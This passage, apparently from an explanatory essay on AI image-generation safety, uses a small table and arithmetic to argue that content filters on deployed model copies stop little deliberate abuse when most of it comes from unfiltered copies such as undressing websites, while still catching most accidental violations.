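| Misuse spread evenly | 900 | 810 | 190 |
| Four fifths from unfiltered copies | 200 | 180 | 820 |

The same proportion of deployments keeps the filter in both rows. In the second row, an average unfiltered copy produces 36 times as many attempts as a filtered one. That ratio is plausible because a single copy on a website built for undressing people could easily produce thousands of times as many attempts as the coat studio's.

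A better filter would barely help in the second case, because even a perfect one would stop only 20% of attempts. Persuading more ordinary businesses to keep their filters wouldn't help much either, since they account for hardly any of the misuse. Stopping much more misuse would require more of the people who misuse models to go through a filter, such as one run by the websites and hosting companies they use.

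Accidental violations are probably spread fairly evenly across deployments, because a customer who asks for a beach scene and gets a nude picture wasn't looking for an unfiltered copy. The same filter, kept by the same 90% of deployments, might then stop about 81% of the accidents and 18% of the deliberate abuse.
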